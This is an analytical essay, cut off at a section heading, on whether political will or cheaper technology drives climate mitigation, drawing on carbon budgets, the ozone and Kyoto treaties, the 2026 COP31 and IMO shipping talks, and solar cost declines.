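# Political will and technology in the speed of climate action, and what the record suggests for governing advanced AI

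## What the question means and where emissions stand

Climate change mitigation means cutting greenhouse gas emissions or removing the gases from the air. Governments have negotiated over it since the early 1990s. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, almost every country has set its own emissions target, officially called a nationally determined contribution (NDC). Their shared aim is to hold warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels while trying to limit it to 1.5°C. Global emissions are still near their record high.

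People tend to explain the slow progress in one of two ways. Some say governments lack the political will to use tools they already have. Others say the pace depends on how cheap clean technology becomes, and that few governments will do much while the clean option costs more. Which explanation is right affects whether people should put their effort into elections, laws and treaties or into laboratories and factories.

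The answer also matters for advanced artificial intelligence. Governments are now deciding how quickly to act on it, and there too, precautions cost money today while the worst harms, if they come, lie ahead. Climate policy has a longer record to learn from, at more than thirty years.

### Why speed matters

A good part of the carbon dioxide (CO2) that a power station emits today will still be in the air centuries from now, so peak warming depends mostly on the total that people have ever emitted and only loosely on emissions in any one year. Each level of warming therefore has a carbon budget, the amount of CO2 the world can still emit before passing that level. In *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), the Global Carbon Project, an international research group that publishes yearly carbon accounts, put the remaining budget for 1.5°C at 150 billion tonnes. The group expects the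 world to emit 43.3 billion tonnes in 2026, 38.2 billion from fossil fuels and 5.1 billion from land-use change such as deforestation.

At a constant 43.3 billion tonnes a year, the budget lasts 150 ÷ 43.3, or about 3.5 years. Suppose instead that emissions start falling at once, in a straight line to zero. The total is then the area of a triangle 43.3 high and T years long:

½ × 43.3 × T = 150, so T ≈ 6.9 years

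That is about seven years, with annual emissions falling by more than 6 billion tonnes each year, more than the world now emits in a year from land-use change.

If emissions continue at today's rate for one more year, 106.7 billion tonnes of the budget will remain, and a straight-line decline to zero can then take no more than 4.9 years, two years less than if it started now. The 150 billion tonne budget is uncertain. Any budget corresponds to some probability of staying under the limit, and a higher probability requires a smaller budget. But even a budget twice as large would last only seven years at the present rate.

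Emissions will still matter after warming passes 1.5°C, because every higher limit has its own carbon budget. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates that every five more years of emissions at current levels add around 200 billion tonnes of CO2 and about 0.1°C to peak warming, according to the summary reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). UNEP now treats overshoot, a period in which warming exceeds a limit before coming back below it, as unavoidable for 1.5°C. Even on the best path still open, returning below 1.5°C would require removing roughly 320 billion tonnes of CO2 from the air this century, more than seven years of present emissions, and UNEP is unsure that this is possible.

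### The scoreboard

Each year UNEP measures the emissions gap, the difference between where emissions are heading and where a temperature goal requires them to be. The 2026 edition, *The point of return*, puts emissions in 2025 at 58.4 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). This is larger than the Global Carbon Project's total because UNEP also counts methane, nitrous oxide and fluorinated gases, converting each into the amount of CO2 that would cause the same warming.

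Emissions growth has slowed from an average of 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8% a year since 2016. For CO2 alone, the Global Carbon Project finds a sharper slowdown, from 1.7% a year in the previous decade to 0.3% in the latest one.

It is harder to say whether emissions have peaked. The 2025 total was about 0.16 billion tonnes below that of 2024, which is well within the margin of error. The drop came from land use, partly because there were fewer wildfires, while fossil fuel emissions rose. For 2026, the Global Carbon Project expects fossil emissions to fall by 0.4%, because solar and wind power are expanding and the Iran conflict has probably reduced oil use temporarily. It expects total CO2 emissions to exceed their 2025 level, however, because land-use emissions are rising. Glen Peters, one of the researchers, cautions that a one-year drop counts as a peak only if structural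 change caused it.

UNEP compares this with its "lowest possible" overshoot path, on which warming peaks at around 1.7–1.8°C and has roughly even odds of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. Countries would have to cut emissions 18% below 2025 levels by 2030 and 45% by 2035. Their pledges, if carried out in full, would cut emissions 5–8% by 2030 and 11–15% by 2035, at best a third of the cut required by 2035. The path requires average cuts of 5.7% a year for ten years. Desdemona Despair's reprint shows that if countries had started in 2019, 5.0% a year would have been enough for a safer path that barely exceeded 1.5°C.

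The new edition of UNEP's report puts the 2035 gap between pledges and the 1.5°C path at 16 billion tonnes, compared with the 25 billion that the previous year's benchmark would have given. Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist at Imperial College London who contributed to the report, warned that the smaller gap does not indicate progress. UNEP had to give up the older path because emissions had not fallen in time, and the new path allows temperatures to peak higher.

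Projections of warming depend heavily on which promises one believes. UNEP's projections appear in Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026) and in Rogelj's account. Climate Action Tracker, an independent group of analysts, published another set in *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026). The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mostly rich governments on energy, gives a third estimate in its *World Energy Outlook 2026*, which Evans (2026) covers in *IEA*.

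| If governments… | Warming by 2100 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| keep only current policies | 2.8°C | UNEP, in Deccan Chronicle |
| keep only current policies | 2.7°C | Climate Action Tracker |
| meet their pledges for 2030 and 2035 | 2.6°C | UNEP and Climate Action Tracker |
| also meet their long-term targets | 2.1°C | UNEP, in Rogelj, and Climate Action Tracker |
| stay on the IEA's present course | at least 2.4°C | IEA, in Evans |

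If countries met their pledges instead of just continuing current policies, projected warming would fall by only 0.1 or 0.2°C. Meeting their net-zero targets as well would lower it by about another half a degree, but most of those targets are due decades from now, when few of the politicians who announced them will still hold office.

The IEA's figure is lower than UNEP's 2.8°C mainly because the IEA counts more policies. Its Stated Policies Scenario includes measures that governments have firmly developed but not yet brought into force, while its Current Policies Scenario leaves them out. The 2025 edition projected 2.5°C of warming under stated policies (IEA, *Stepping up the pace of change?*) and 2.9°C under current policies (Carbon Brief, *IEA*). The new 2.4°C figure almost certainly assumes stated policies. Another reason is that UNEP customarily reports a temperature that the world has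 a two-in-three chance of staying under, whereas the IEA reports a middle estimate, which is lower for the same emissions.

The IEA's scenarios differ in their assumptions about technology as well as politics. The IEA's *Context and scenario design*, which describes the 2025 edition, says the modellers took a generally cautious view of how fast new technologies can spread under current policies. The 0.4°C difference between the two scenarios therefore can't be attributed to political will alone.

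### What policy and technology can change

The Japanese energy economist Yoichi Kaya broke emissions from energy into four factors:

CO2 = population × income per person × energy per unit of income × CO2 per unit of energy

This is the Kaya identity. It is true by definition, since everything on the right cancels except CO2, so it can't explain anything by itself, but it helps show which terms climate policy has to change. Few governments would shrink their population or economy to cut emissions, and the IEA uses the same population and GDP in all its scenarios. That leaves the two energy terms. Insulation, efficient motors and a shift from heavy industry towards services reduce the energy used per unit of income. Solar panels, wind turbines, nuclear reactors and a switch from coal to gas reduce the CO2 emitted per unit of energy.

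A rough example shows how fast those two terms must fall. If population grows by 1% a year and income per person by 2%, cutting emissions by UNEP's 5.7% a year requires energy per unit of income and CO2 per unit of energy to fall by a combined 8.5% a year. (UNEP's target covers all greenhouse gases, so applying it to energy CO2 is a simplification.) If energy per unit of income falls by 2% a year, CO2 per unit of energy must fall by about 6.6% a year for a decade.

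Policy and technology act on the same two terms. A carbon tax and cheaper solar panels both make coal power more expensive relative to solar power. Both lower CO2 per unit of energy, so we can't tell from emissions data alone which one caused the drop. To separate their effects, we need a definition of political will that doesn't depend on emissions.

### Political will and the technological fix

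The usual starting point for defining political will is *Defining Political Will*, a 2010 article by Lori Ann Post, Amber Raile and Eric Raile. In their definition, political will exists when enough decision-makers share an understanding of a problem on the formal agenda and are committed to supporting a policy solution they all regard as potentially effective. That commitment includes being ready to bear the policy's costs. Which decision-makers are needed depends on the institutions. A majority in parliament may be enough, or the support of a president or a court that can block the law may also be needed.

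An observer can look for political will before any emissions change by checking whether the government budgeted money for climate action, whether legislators voted for a measure that would hurt some of their own constituents, and whether ministers kept that measure when fuel prices rose. Speeches are weaker evidence because politicians risk little by giving them.

Political will can help explain the speed of emissions cuts only if it is measured separately from them. If the only evidence that governments lacked will is that emissions fell slowly, then a lack of will can't also explain why they fell slowly. Political will inferred this way would fit any rate of cuts, so it can't be used to predict one.

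The United States in 2026 shows how misleading it can be to infer political will from emissions. The Global Carbon Project expects American fossil emissions to fall by 1.3% this year, mainly because coal use is coming down from a spike caused by high gas prices and cold weather the year before. Over the same period, Rogelj attributes the worsening of UNEP's warming outlook chiefly to the rollback of American climate policy. Anyone judging by emissions alone would conclude that American political will had strengthened. Pledges can mislead too. Rogelj notes that countries on track to meet theirs have typically set targets much weaker than what existing trends would achieve, so meeting them requires no commitment.

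The physicist Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, popularised the term "technological fix" in the 1960s for a technology meant to solve a social problem without first changing behaviour or politics. His examples included the intrauterine device for population growth, which a woman could choose once instead of deciding on contraception repeatedly, and cheap nuclear desalination for water shortages, which would spare governments from having to persuade people to use less. Weinberg thought that changing the habits of millions was slow and uncertain, and that engineers could sometimes make it unnecessary. He didn't think engineers could replace social reformers. Fixes left deeper problems in place and could create new ones, but they could give society more time to deal with them.

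The two definitions overlap, and much of the argument depends on that overlap. Decision-makers can only commit to a policy if they think it will work and they accept its cost. A cheaper battery changes both judgments, so it may create political will where there was none, without anyone becoming more concerned about the climate.

### Three positions

Climate Action Tracker's analysts think the shortage is of political will. They find that government action has essentially stalled for five years, with steps forward and back cancelling out, although solutions are "available and cheaper than ever". The research institute Climate Analytics similarly blames governments' repeated failure to cut emissions in *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026). Scoop's *Big Miss By The IEA In Latest WEO Report* includes a statement that getting below 1.5°C is "still possible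 with political will". Anne Olhoff, one of UNEP's authors, sounds close to this view when she says, "We've spent decades postponing cuts to emissions" (quoted in Shah's *Five Facts You Need To Know*, 2026), because "postponing" suggests that the cuts were possible.

Some people think the main shortage is technology rather than political will, at least for much of the economy. Bill Gates argued in *How to Avoid a Climate Disaster* (2021) that the world will reach zero emissions only once innovation has shrunk the green premium, the extra cost of a clean option over the polluting one, enough for poorer countries to pay it. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. made the political half of the argument in *The Climate Fix* (2010), where he proposed an "iron law" that economic growth takes priority when it conflicts with emissions cuts. On this view, political will is low and roughly fixed,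 so it is sensible to make climate action depend less on it.

The Energy Transitions Commission, a coalition of companies and energy specialists, sides with the first camp in its headline. Its *Energy Transition Monitor 2026* (2026) calls the transition "a speed and delivery challenge, not a technology challenge". The evidence in the report is more mixed. Solar power, batteries and electric cars are exceeding expectations, but the commission finds that progress is rapid only in sectors where the economics are already favourable. Industry and transport still depend heavily on fossil fuels. That is roughly what Gates would predict, though the same pattern would appear if governments had never paid to make clean steel cheap.

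A third group argues that political will and technology produce each other. In *Winning Coalitions for Climate Policy* (2015), Jonas Meckling and colleagues argued that governments that first support clean industries create firms and workers with an interest in stricter climate rules, and that these allies later make carbon pricing politically possible. Political scientists use the term "policy feedback" for the way a policy creates winners or losers who then defend or attack it. In *Technology as a Driver of Climate and Energy Politics* (2017), Tobias Schmidt and Sebastian Sewerin made the related argument that falling technology costs change what politicians are prepared to do.

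This third view, that political will and technology each cause the other, is attractive, but it can fit almost any history. It is useful only if it specifies an order of events. Public money must come before the fall in cost, the fall in cost must come before the stricter law, and identifiable people who gained from the earlier step must have pushed for the later one. The account fails for any case in which costs fell without public support, or in which governments passed strict laws while the clean option was still expensive and had no industry behind it.

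### Two counterfactual tests

Two questions help to tell these positions apart in any particular case: what would have happened if the politics alone had been different, and what would have happened if the technology alone had been different.

To separate politics from technology, one can compare countries that could buy the same equipment at similar prices in the same year, or one country before and after a change of government. If emissions or construction differ, politics had an effect that technology can't explain. If they hardly differ, political will mattered less than campaigners suppose.

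Holding politics constant while technology varies is harder, because government policy usually changes while prices fall. One approach is to compare sectors under a single government. If it cleans up electricity but not cement, its commitment to climate action is presumably the same in both, so the available technology is a likelier explanation, though cement makers may also lobby better. Another approach is to find places where clean energy spread after its price fell, even though the government had shown little interest in the climate.

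Neither comparison is a controlled experiment. Countries differ in sunshine, gas reserves and income, and a war can change emissions more in a year than a law does. The harder problem is that the technology on sale depends partly on what governments paid for in the past. Two countries buying the same cheap solar panel in 2026 may differ only in their politics, but the panel is cheap because of decisions other governments made twenty years earlier. The answer to both questions can therefore change with the starting date, and progress that seems to come from technology over ten years may turn out to be largely the result of policy when viewed over forty.

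## The ozone treaty and the climate treaties

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 got rid of nearly all the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. People who think political will sets the pace of climate action point out that governments solved a global problem once they committed to it. People who think technology sets the pace reply that chemical companies already had substitutes, whereas nobody had a cheap substitute for coal and oil when the climate talks began. Which view Montreal better supports depends on whether the substitutes existed before the treaty or were developed because of it.

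### How the Montreal Protocol worked

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to cool refrigerators, make foam, propel aerosol sprays and clean circuit boards. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that these gases drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and frees chlorine that destroys ozone. With less ozone, more ultraviolet radiation reaches the ground and causes skin cancer. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later about two dozen governments signed the Montreal Protocol.

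The Montreal Protocol at first required rich members only to freeze their use of CFCs at the 1986 level and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. Developing countries got ten more years. In 1990 members agreed to end CFC use in rich countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. An unusual clause made these changes easier by letting a two-thirds majority speed up the schedule for any chemical already on the list. The new dates bound every member without another round of ratification. Before each decision, expert panels that included many engineers from companies using CFCs reported on what industry could now replace.

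The treaty limited trade with countries that had not joined. Members could not import CFCs from them, and later rules stopped members from selling them CFCs or buying their refrigerators and air conditioners. A country that stayed out to keep making cheap CFCs would have had fewer and fewer customers.

Poorer countries also wanted money. China and India did not join until after 1990, when rich members set up the Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. Both joined within about two years, and every UN member state now belongs to the treaty. The ozone layer is slowly recovering. Some of the replacement gases, the hydrofluorocarbons, are strong greenhouse gases, and in 2016 members agreed to cut those too.

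### A free-riding example

Free riding means benefiting from others' efforts without contributing. Suppose ten countries each decide whether to cut emissions. Each cut costs the country that makes it 3 units and gives every country, including that one, a benefit of 1 unit. If k other countries cut, a country ends up with k + 1 − 3 = k − 2 units if it joins them and k units if it does nothing.

| Other countries that cut | Result if this country cuts | Result if it does not |
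|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 9 | 7 | 9 |

Cutting leaves the country 2 worse off in every row. If all ten reason this way, nobody cuts and each gets 0, although each would get 7 if they all cut.

A political solution is to penalise countries that don't cut. With a penalty of p, doing nothing yields k − p, which is worse than k − 2 whenever p is above 2. If every country believes the penalty will be enforced, they all cut and none is penalised. The technological solution is to make cutting cheaper. Once a cut costs less than 1, a country gains by cutting even if no other country does, so it needs no treaty.

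A lower cost reduces the penalty a treaty needs, and a penalty reduces how far the cost has to fall. If a cut costs c, the penalty only has to exceed c − 1. Halving the cost from 3 to 1.5 therefore reduces the necessary penalty by three quarters, from 2 to 0.5. At that cost, a fairly weak treaty could work even though no country would yet act alone.

Countries can also pay one another to cut. When a tenth country cuts, the other nine gain 9 between them, which is more than enough to cover its loss of 2. Each of the nine would prefer the others to pay, so the Multilateral Fund assigns every rich member a share of the contributions.

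The Montreal Protocol's trade limits made it costly for countries to stay out, and its fund lowered the cost of joining. But scholars disagree about whether CFC cuts were already cheap in 1987.

### Did the substitutes already exist?

Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) argues that because substitutes for CFCs were "available or likely", the benefits of ending CFC production far exceeded the costs, and rich countries could afford to pay poorer ones not to build new CFC industries. That phrase leaves open whether the substitutes already existed or were only expected.

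Substitutes existed for the CFCs in spray cans, and American companies had switched to them after the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. For car air conditioning and refrigerators, chemists knew of a promising gas called HFC-134a, but no company was selling it in quantity. It still needed toxicity tests, new lubricants and factories, and the first commercial plants opened about three years after the treaty. Electronics firms had no accepted replacement for the CFC they used to clean circuit boards.

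Edward Parson, a scholar of environmental policy, told this history in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003). In his account, chemical companies looked for substitutes in the late 1970s and largely stopped around 1980, when new regulation began to look unlikely. They resumed when regulation looked likely again. After 1987, the treaty's expert panels brought together people solving the same problems in different companies. The panels' reports kept showing that industry could move faster than governments had assumed, and governments then tightened the schedule.

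*Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (Dugoua, 2025) tested this by comparing patents and scientific articles on molecules that could replace CFCs with those on molecules that had similar industrial uses but no connection to ozone. According to an earlier version of the paper, after governments signed the treaty, patents on CFC substitutes rose by 400% and articles by 500% relative to the comparison group. A summary of the paper makes the stronger claim that almost all of the science and innovation on CFC substitutes was due to the treaty regime.

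That last step seems a little too strong. The comparison group removes trends that affected the whole chemical industry, but it can't remove other shocks that hit only CFCs. Within months of the signing, scientists confirmed that CFCs were causing the Antarctic ozone hole, and American companies also expected domestic rules. Some of the research would probably have happened without the treaty. A patented invention also may never replace any CFCs. Still, a rush of research after 1987 is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies already had what they needed.

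*Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2008) attributes American support for the Montreal Protocol to self-interest. The US Environmental Protection Agency had estimated that the protocol would bring the country benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly from avoided skin cancer deaths, at a cost of $21 billion. Even if no other country had acted, the estimated benefit was about $1.4 trillion. Cutting alone was therefore worthwhile, as Sunstein notes, so the United States did not face the trap in the ten-country example.

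Sunstein and Parson are more compatible than they first appear. The American benefit from acting alone was about 65 times the estimated cost, so acting would have been worthwhile even if substitutes had cost many times more than expected. American officials therefore did not need proven substitutes to support the treaty. But the large American benefit doesn't explain how new refrigerants were developed, or why countries with less to gain agreed to ever faster schedules. The falling cost of substitutes helps to explain why those countries agreed, and evidence from Parson and Dugoua suggests that the treaty did much to lower that cost.

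The period from 1980 to 1986 comes close to a test that holds technology constant. Chemists knew about much the same substitute molecules in 1982 as in 1987, but companies did not expect regulation and spent little on developing them. The reverse test, holding political will constant, is also possible because a single treaty covered uses with good substitutes and uses without them. Members exempted asthma inhalers for years after banning CFCs in other uses, and did the same for growers who relied on the pesticide methyl bromide. So the treaty could speed up the search for substitutes, but its members still delayed bans where the search was slow.

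### From Kyoto to Paris

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 copied part of this design. Rich countries accepted binding limits that would lower their combined emissions by about 5% from 1990 levels by 2008–2012, and developing countries accepted none. Kyoto had poor results, but the Montreal Protocol also consisted of targets and timetables, so something else must explain why the two treaties' results differed. Legal Planet instead concludes from Kyoto that targets and timetables don't work.

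Weak enforcement was part of the reason. Kyoto did not restrict trade with countries outside the treaty. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall plus 30% in the next period, but it could avoid this by refusing a target for that period or by leaving the treaty, as Canada did. In the example's terms, the penalty needed to exceed 2 but was close to zero.

Cost also mattered. The estimates Sunstein used put Kyoto's cost to the United States at $325 billion and its benefit to the country at $12 billion. The US Senate had voted 95–0 before the Kyoto conference against any treaty that spared developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy, and President George W. Bush abandoned the protocol in 2001. To take effect, Kyoto had to be ratified by rich countries that together had produced 55% of the group's CO2 in 1990. The United States had produced about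 36% and Russia 17%, so once the United States withdrew, the treaty could not take effect without Russia. That gave Russia a strong bargaining position, and the EU had to offer it "inducements" to ratify (Kuzemko 2026, *Phase II*). When the commitments took effect in 2005, mitigation policies covered less than a fifth of emissions.

Daniel Magraw, an environmental lawyer, responded that Sunstein's comparison played down real differences between the two problems and put too much trust in cost-benefit analysis. Climate damage is indeed much harder to price than skin cancer deaths. Sunstein's own conclusion later shifted, and *Does Reagan's cost–benefit thinking on ozone show the way on climate?* (Physics Today, 2012) reports his newer view that the benefits of a sensible climate agreement would greatly outweigh its costs.

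At the Copenhagen conference of 2009, governments tried and failed to replace Kyoto with a treaty covering all large emitters, and they disagreed about who was to blame. *17年来首次！COP31无果而终* (Qian, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes a clash between rich and poor countries over targets in which the United States, with some support, refused a binding deal. Ed Miliband, then Britain's climate secretary, accused China of vetoing a goal to halve global emissions by 2050 and even a goal for rich countries to cut theirs by 80%. A small group including the United States, China and India wrote a short accord built on voluntary pledges. Several countries objected, so the conference only "took note" of it.

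The Paris Agreement of 2015 is based on voluntary pledges. Each country must submit a pledge and update it every five years, but it chooses the content and faces no penalty for missing its target. Almost every government could join on those terms because none had to commit to more than it chose. But each country could still leave the work of cutting emissions to others. The agreement's supporters hoped that public scrutiny, rising expectations and cheaper technology would gradually bring about the cuts that penalties had not.

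### The failed pact at COP31

Countries at the yearly climate conference, known as a COP, have never agreed on voting rules, so they decide by consensus and any country can block a decision. At COP28 in 2023, they agreed to "transition away" from fossil fuels. At COP30 in 2025, the Brazilian hosts launched a voluntary plan to curb fossil fuels, along with a goal of tripling money for adaptation, according to Carbon Brief's *COP30* (2025). The main dispute at COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026 was whether to mention the transition away from fossil fuels again.

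Turkey and Australia, which led the COP31 talks together, proposed an overall political statement called the "Antalya pact". *COP31 ends with no major deal* (Das, 2026) reports that the final draft reaffirmed the 1.5°C goal, called for electricity to supply 35% of the energy people use by 2035 and promoted a large expansion of carbon capture. The draft did not explicitly mention moving away from fossil fuels. The pact failed on 22 November, making COP31 the first COP since Copenhagen to end without a political agreement.

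MarineLink's *Saudi Arabia's Fossil Fuel Stance at Center of COP31 Collapse* (2026) reports that European and island negotiators blamed Saudi Arabia. They told Reuters that Saudi officials had frequent access to the Turkish hosts while others struggled to get meetings, and that Saudi Arabia insisted throughout that the text leave out fossil fuels and include carbon capture. The hosts denied favouring anyone. Several negotiators added that the lack of active American engagement had strengthened Saudi Arabia's negotiating position.

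Saudi officials present their position as a choice of method. Their energy minister said at the conference that countries share a goal but not necessarily a path to it, according to Muser Press' *Saudi Arabia accused of playing spoiler after COP failure* (2026). The kingdom also had a lot to lose. Oil brought in 52% of government revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and the International Monetary Fund expected the war in the region to shrink the Saudi economy by 3.3% that year. India was among the other countries resisting the fossil fuel wording, according to Outlook India's *COP31 Stalls* (2026).

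Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU. Writing for the Third World Network, which follows the talks from a developing-country perspective, they say that many developing countries were ready to accept the pact despite its flaws, and that the EU sank it by threatening to walk out unless it included the fossil fuel wording. They also report complaints of hypocrisy, because Europe was buying gas from Africa at the time.

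The African Group could also have supported the texts while objecting to parts of them. It complained that the draft included a promise to triple adaptation finance by 2035 but no baseline, and that negotiators had dropped a proposal for at least $120 billion a year. The COP Observatory's *Who gets to explain a failure?* (2026), by Jen Iris Allan, describes how the conference president cut off the group's speaker while the EU gave its version of events to the cameras.

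Both sides used the veto. Oil producers and their allies kept fossil fuels out of the draft, and then the EU, Panama, Norway, Vanuatu, the Marshall Islands, Belize and a few others refused to adopt a draft that did not mention them. Each camp's headcount is unreliable. About 130 countries backed a letter demanding the fossil fuel wording, while Chatterjee and Kung count more than 100 developing countries that did not support it. These counts add up to more than 230, but fewer than 200 countries take part, so at least 30 must appear in both. Some groups evidently spoke for members who disagreed. Allan points out that a delegation gives up little by signing a letter, so signatures are also weak evidence of political will.

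The loss in Antalya is easy to overstate. The pact set no emissions limit for any country. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that negotiators adopted many narrower decisions and that around 80 countries signed up separately to the 35% electricity goal.

### The carbon price on shipping

A proposed carbon price for ships would have had much stronger enforcement. Shipping produces about 3% of global greenhouse gas emissions, mostly outside any country's borders. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), a UN agency, regulates it. In 2023 the IMO's members set a target of net-zero emissions by or around 2050, and in April 2025 they approved a "net-zero framework" to enforce it.

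Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes how the framework would work. It set a stricter and a looser limit on emissions per unit of energy in a ship's fuel, and tightened both from 2028 to 2035. A ship that exceeded either limit would have to buy "remedial units", which the 2025 draft priced at $100 per tonne of CO2 equivalent for emissions between the two limits and $380 for emissions above the looser one. The money would go into a fund to help developing countries clean up their shipping. Like the Montreal Protocol, the framework had a schedule, a penalty and a fund.

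Members were due to adopt the framework in October 2025. Under heavy American pressure, including threats of tariffs and visa restrictions, they voted 57 to 49 to wait a year. They met again in London this week, and on 4 December 2026 MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026) reported another delay. The United States and Saudi Arabia oppose any mandatory price, and Washington proposes a voluntary reward scheme that would count liquefied natural gas as a clean alternative. Carbon Brief reports that the EU, China, Brazil and small island states back the framework. World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) says most countries supported the framework's core design and attributes the delay to "a handful".

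Negotiators will now work from a weaker outline. It replaces the two limits with one that would later split in two, and it leaves the numbers open. It also lets shipping companies that miss their targets invest in clean shipping projects instead of paying into the fund. Companies could earn returns on those investments, so they might profit from missing a target. The rules would start in 2029 at the earliest, and ships would have to comply from 2030. Talks resume in April 2027.

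The IMO, unlike the COPs, can adopt such rules by a two-thirds vote. Members did not vote this time because a forced decision could have made it harder to agree on the guidelines and checks the rules would need, according to the IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). Dropping the COPs' consensus rule, as many people proposed after Antalya, would therefore help less than it might seem to. Large countries can still pressure smaller ones before a vote and obstruct the rules after it.

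Technology hasn't solved the problem of shipping's emissions either. Biofuels more than doubled their share of reported ship fuel in 2025, but only to 1.2%. The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, wants global rules so that its members can justify investing billions of dollars in cleaner ships and fuels. The politics changed faster than the technology. The United States joined the consensus on the 2023 target but by 2025 was fighting the means of meeting it, while the choice of fuels had hardly changed.

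### Free riding or domestic conflict

In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), the political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argue that fear of free riders doesn't explain climate policy. If it did, governments would act when others acted and stop when others stopped, but they find little sign of this. Several Nordic countries taxed carbon in the early 1990s, before any treaty set targets. When the United States abandoned Kyoto, most other members ratified it anyway. Aklin and Mildenberger argue that climate policy depends on conflicts inside each country between those who would gain from it and those who would lose, such as coal companies and their workers, and that a government acts when the winners are stronger.

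Amanda Kennard and Keith Schnakenberg replied in 2023 that free-riding theory doesn't predict such copying. In the ten-country example, a country that cuts emissions ends up 2 worse off whether none of the others cut or all nine do, so it has no reason to react to what they do. A government that ignores its neighbours may therefore still be free riding. One country's carbon tax doesn't refute the theory either, because the theory allows countries to do something as long as they do less than would be best for all of them together.

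That answers the evidence well, but partly by making the theory predict less. If free riding is compatible both with taxing carbon and with doing nothing, something else has to explain why Sweden taxed carbon and the United States didn't. National totals of costs and benefits don't explain it very well. Orszag and Dinan (2008) point out in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto* that Britain was reluctant to limit ozone-depleting chemicals but supported limits on greenhouse gases, the reverse of the American pattern. *Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, makes the general objection that national policy doesn't always follow such totals. Kuzemko's history of the years after Kyoto also fits the domestic account. Governments mostly chose to support clean alternatives, which promised new business and jobs, and avoided phasing out fossil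 fuels. No country had a target for doing so before 2015.

In the example, every country would vote for a penalty that bound all ten, because each would go from 0 to 7. The shipping framework was such a penalty and would have applied to ships of every flag, so a government worried only about free riders should have welcomed it. The governments that fought it must face different costs or benefits. Suppose one of the ten is an oil exporter whose cut costs 12, because it loses its main source of income. Even if all ten cut, it ends up with 10 − 12 = −2 and would rather nobody cut. A better enforcement clause would not change its position. It would need compensation or another source of income, or the others would have to go ahead without it.

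Free riding still affects countries that want to act, largely through trade. The EU has long given heavy industry free emission permits because it feared production would move abroad, and it now charges some importers for the carbon in their goods. Chatterjee and Kung list that charge among the developing countries' grievances in Antalya. Foreign free riders therefore give domestic opponents of climate policy one of their better arguments. When a government cites foreign competition, it's often hard to tell whether it is worried about free riding or protecting a favoured industry. The domestic account better explains who blocks agreements, but free riding helps to explain why even willing countries do too little.

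### What lowered the warming projections

In its 2025 report, UNEP estimated that current policies would lead to 2.8°C of warming this century, down from just below 4°C under the policies in place when governments adopted the Paris Agreement. Carbon Brief reported that UNEP called the agreement "pivotal" in this drop, but UNEP did not estimate how much of it was due to the agreement and how much to cheaper technology.

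Some of the fall in projected warming may not reflect real progress. Analysts in 2015 had to guess how much coal the world would burn decades later, and many guessed too high. Updated methods also accounted for a third of the 0.3°C fall in pledge-based projections between UNEP's 2024 and 2025 reports.

Several details suggest that the pledges did less than technology to cut emissions. Even if countries met their pledges in full, projected warming would be only slightly lower than under current policies. UNEP expects Russia and Turkey to cut emissions faster than they pledged, so their pledges can hardly be driving the cuts. It expected emissions in China, the largest emitter, to peak in 2025 because renewable power was growing faster than demand for electricity. Solar panels had also become much cheaper before the Paris conference, largely because of earlier national subsidies.

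UNEP, however, credits the Paris Agreement with spreading renewable energy targets and policies. Those policies created demand for solar panels, wind turbines and batteries, and larger production made them cheaper still. Some of technology's contribution since 2015 is therefore also due to the agreement.

For this reason the two shares need not add up to 100%. Suppose, with invented numbers, that projected warming fell by 1.2°C, but would have fallen by only 0.7°C without Paris, and by only 0.3°C with Paris but no cheaper technology. Paris then accounts for 0.5°C and cheaper technology for 0.9°C, a total of 1.4°C, which is 0.2°C more than the whole fall. Each camp can fairly count that 0.2°C because it needed both.

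Nobody has convincingly estimated how much of the fall is due to the Paris Agreement, because that requires knowing what governments would have done after 2015 without it. Cheaper technology probably accounts for more of the fall than the agreement does. But much of that technology was cheap because a few governments had begun paying for it well before 2015, though no treaty required them to.

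## Solar power: how subsidies and falling costs fed each other

Solar panels cost about $29 per watt of capacity to make in 1980 and $1.08 in 2012, in 2015 dollars (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, 2018). By 2025 Chinese factories were selling them for roughly ten US cents a watt. Millions of buyers now choose solar power for its price, but hardly anyone would have bought the expensive early panels without government money. How much credit the subsidies deserve depends on who paid and how much the buying itself made panels cheaper.

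### Who paid

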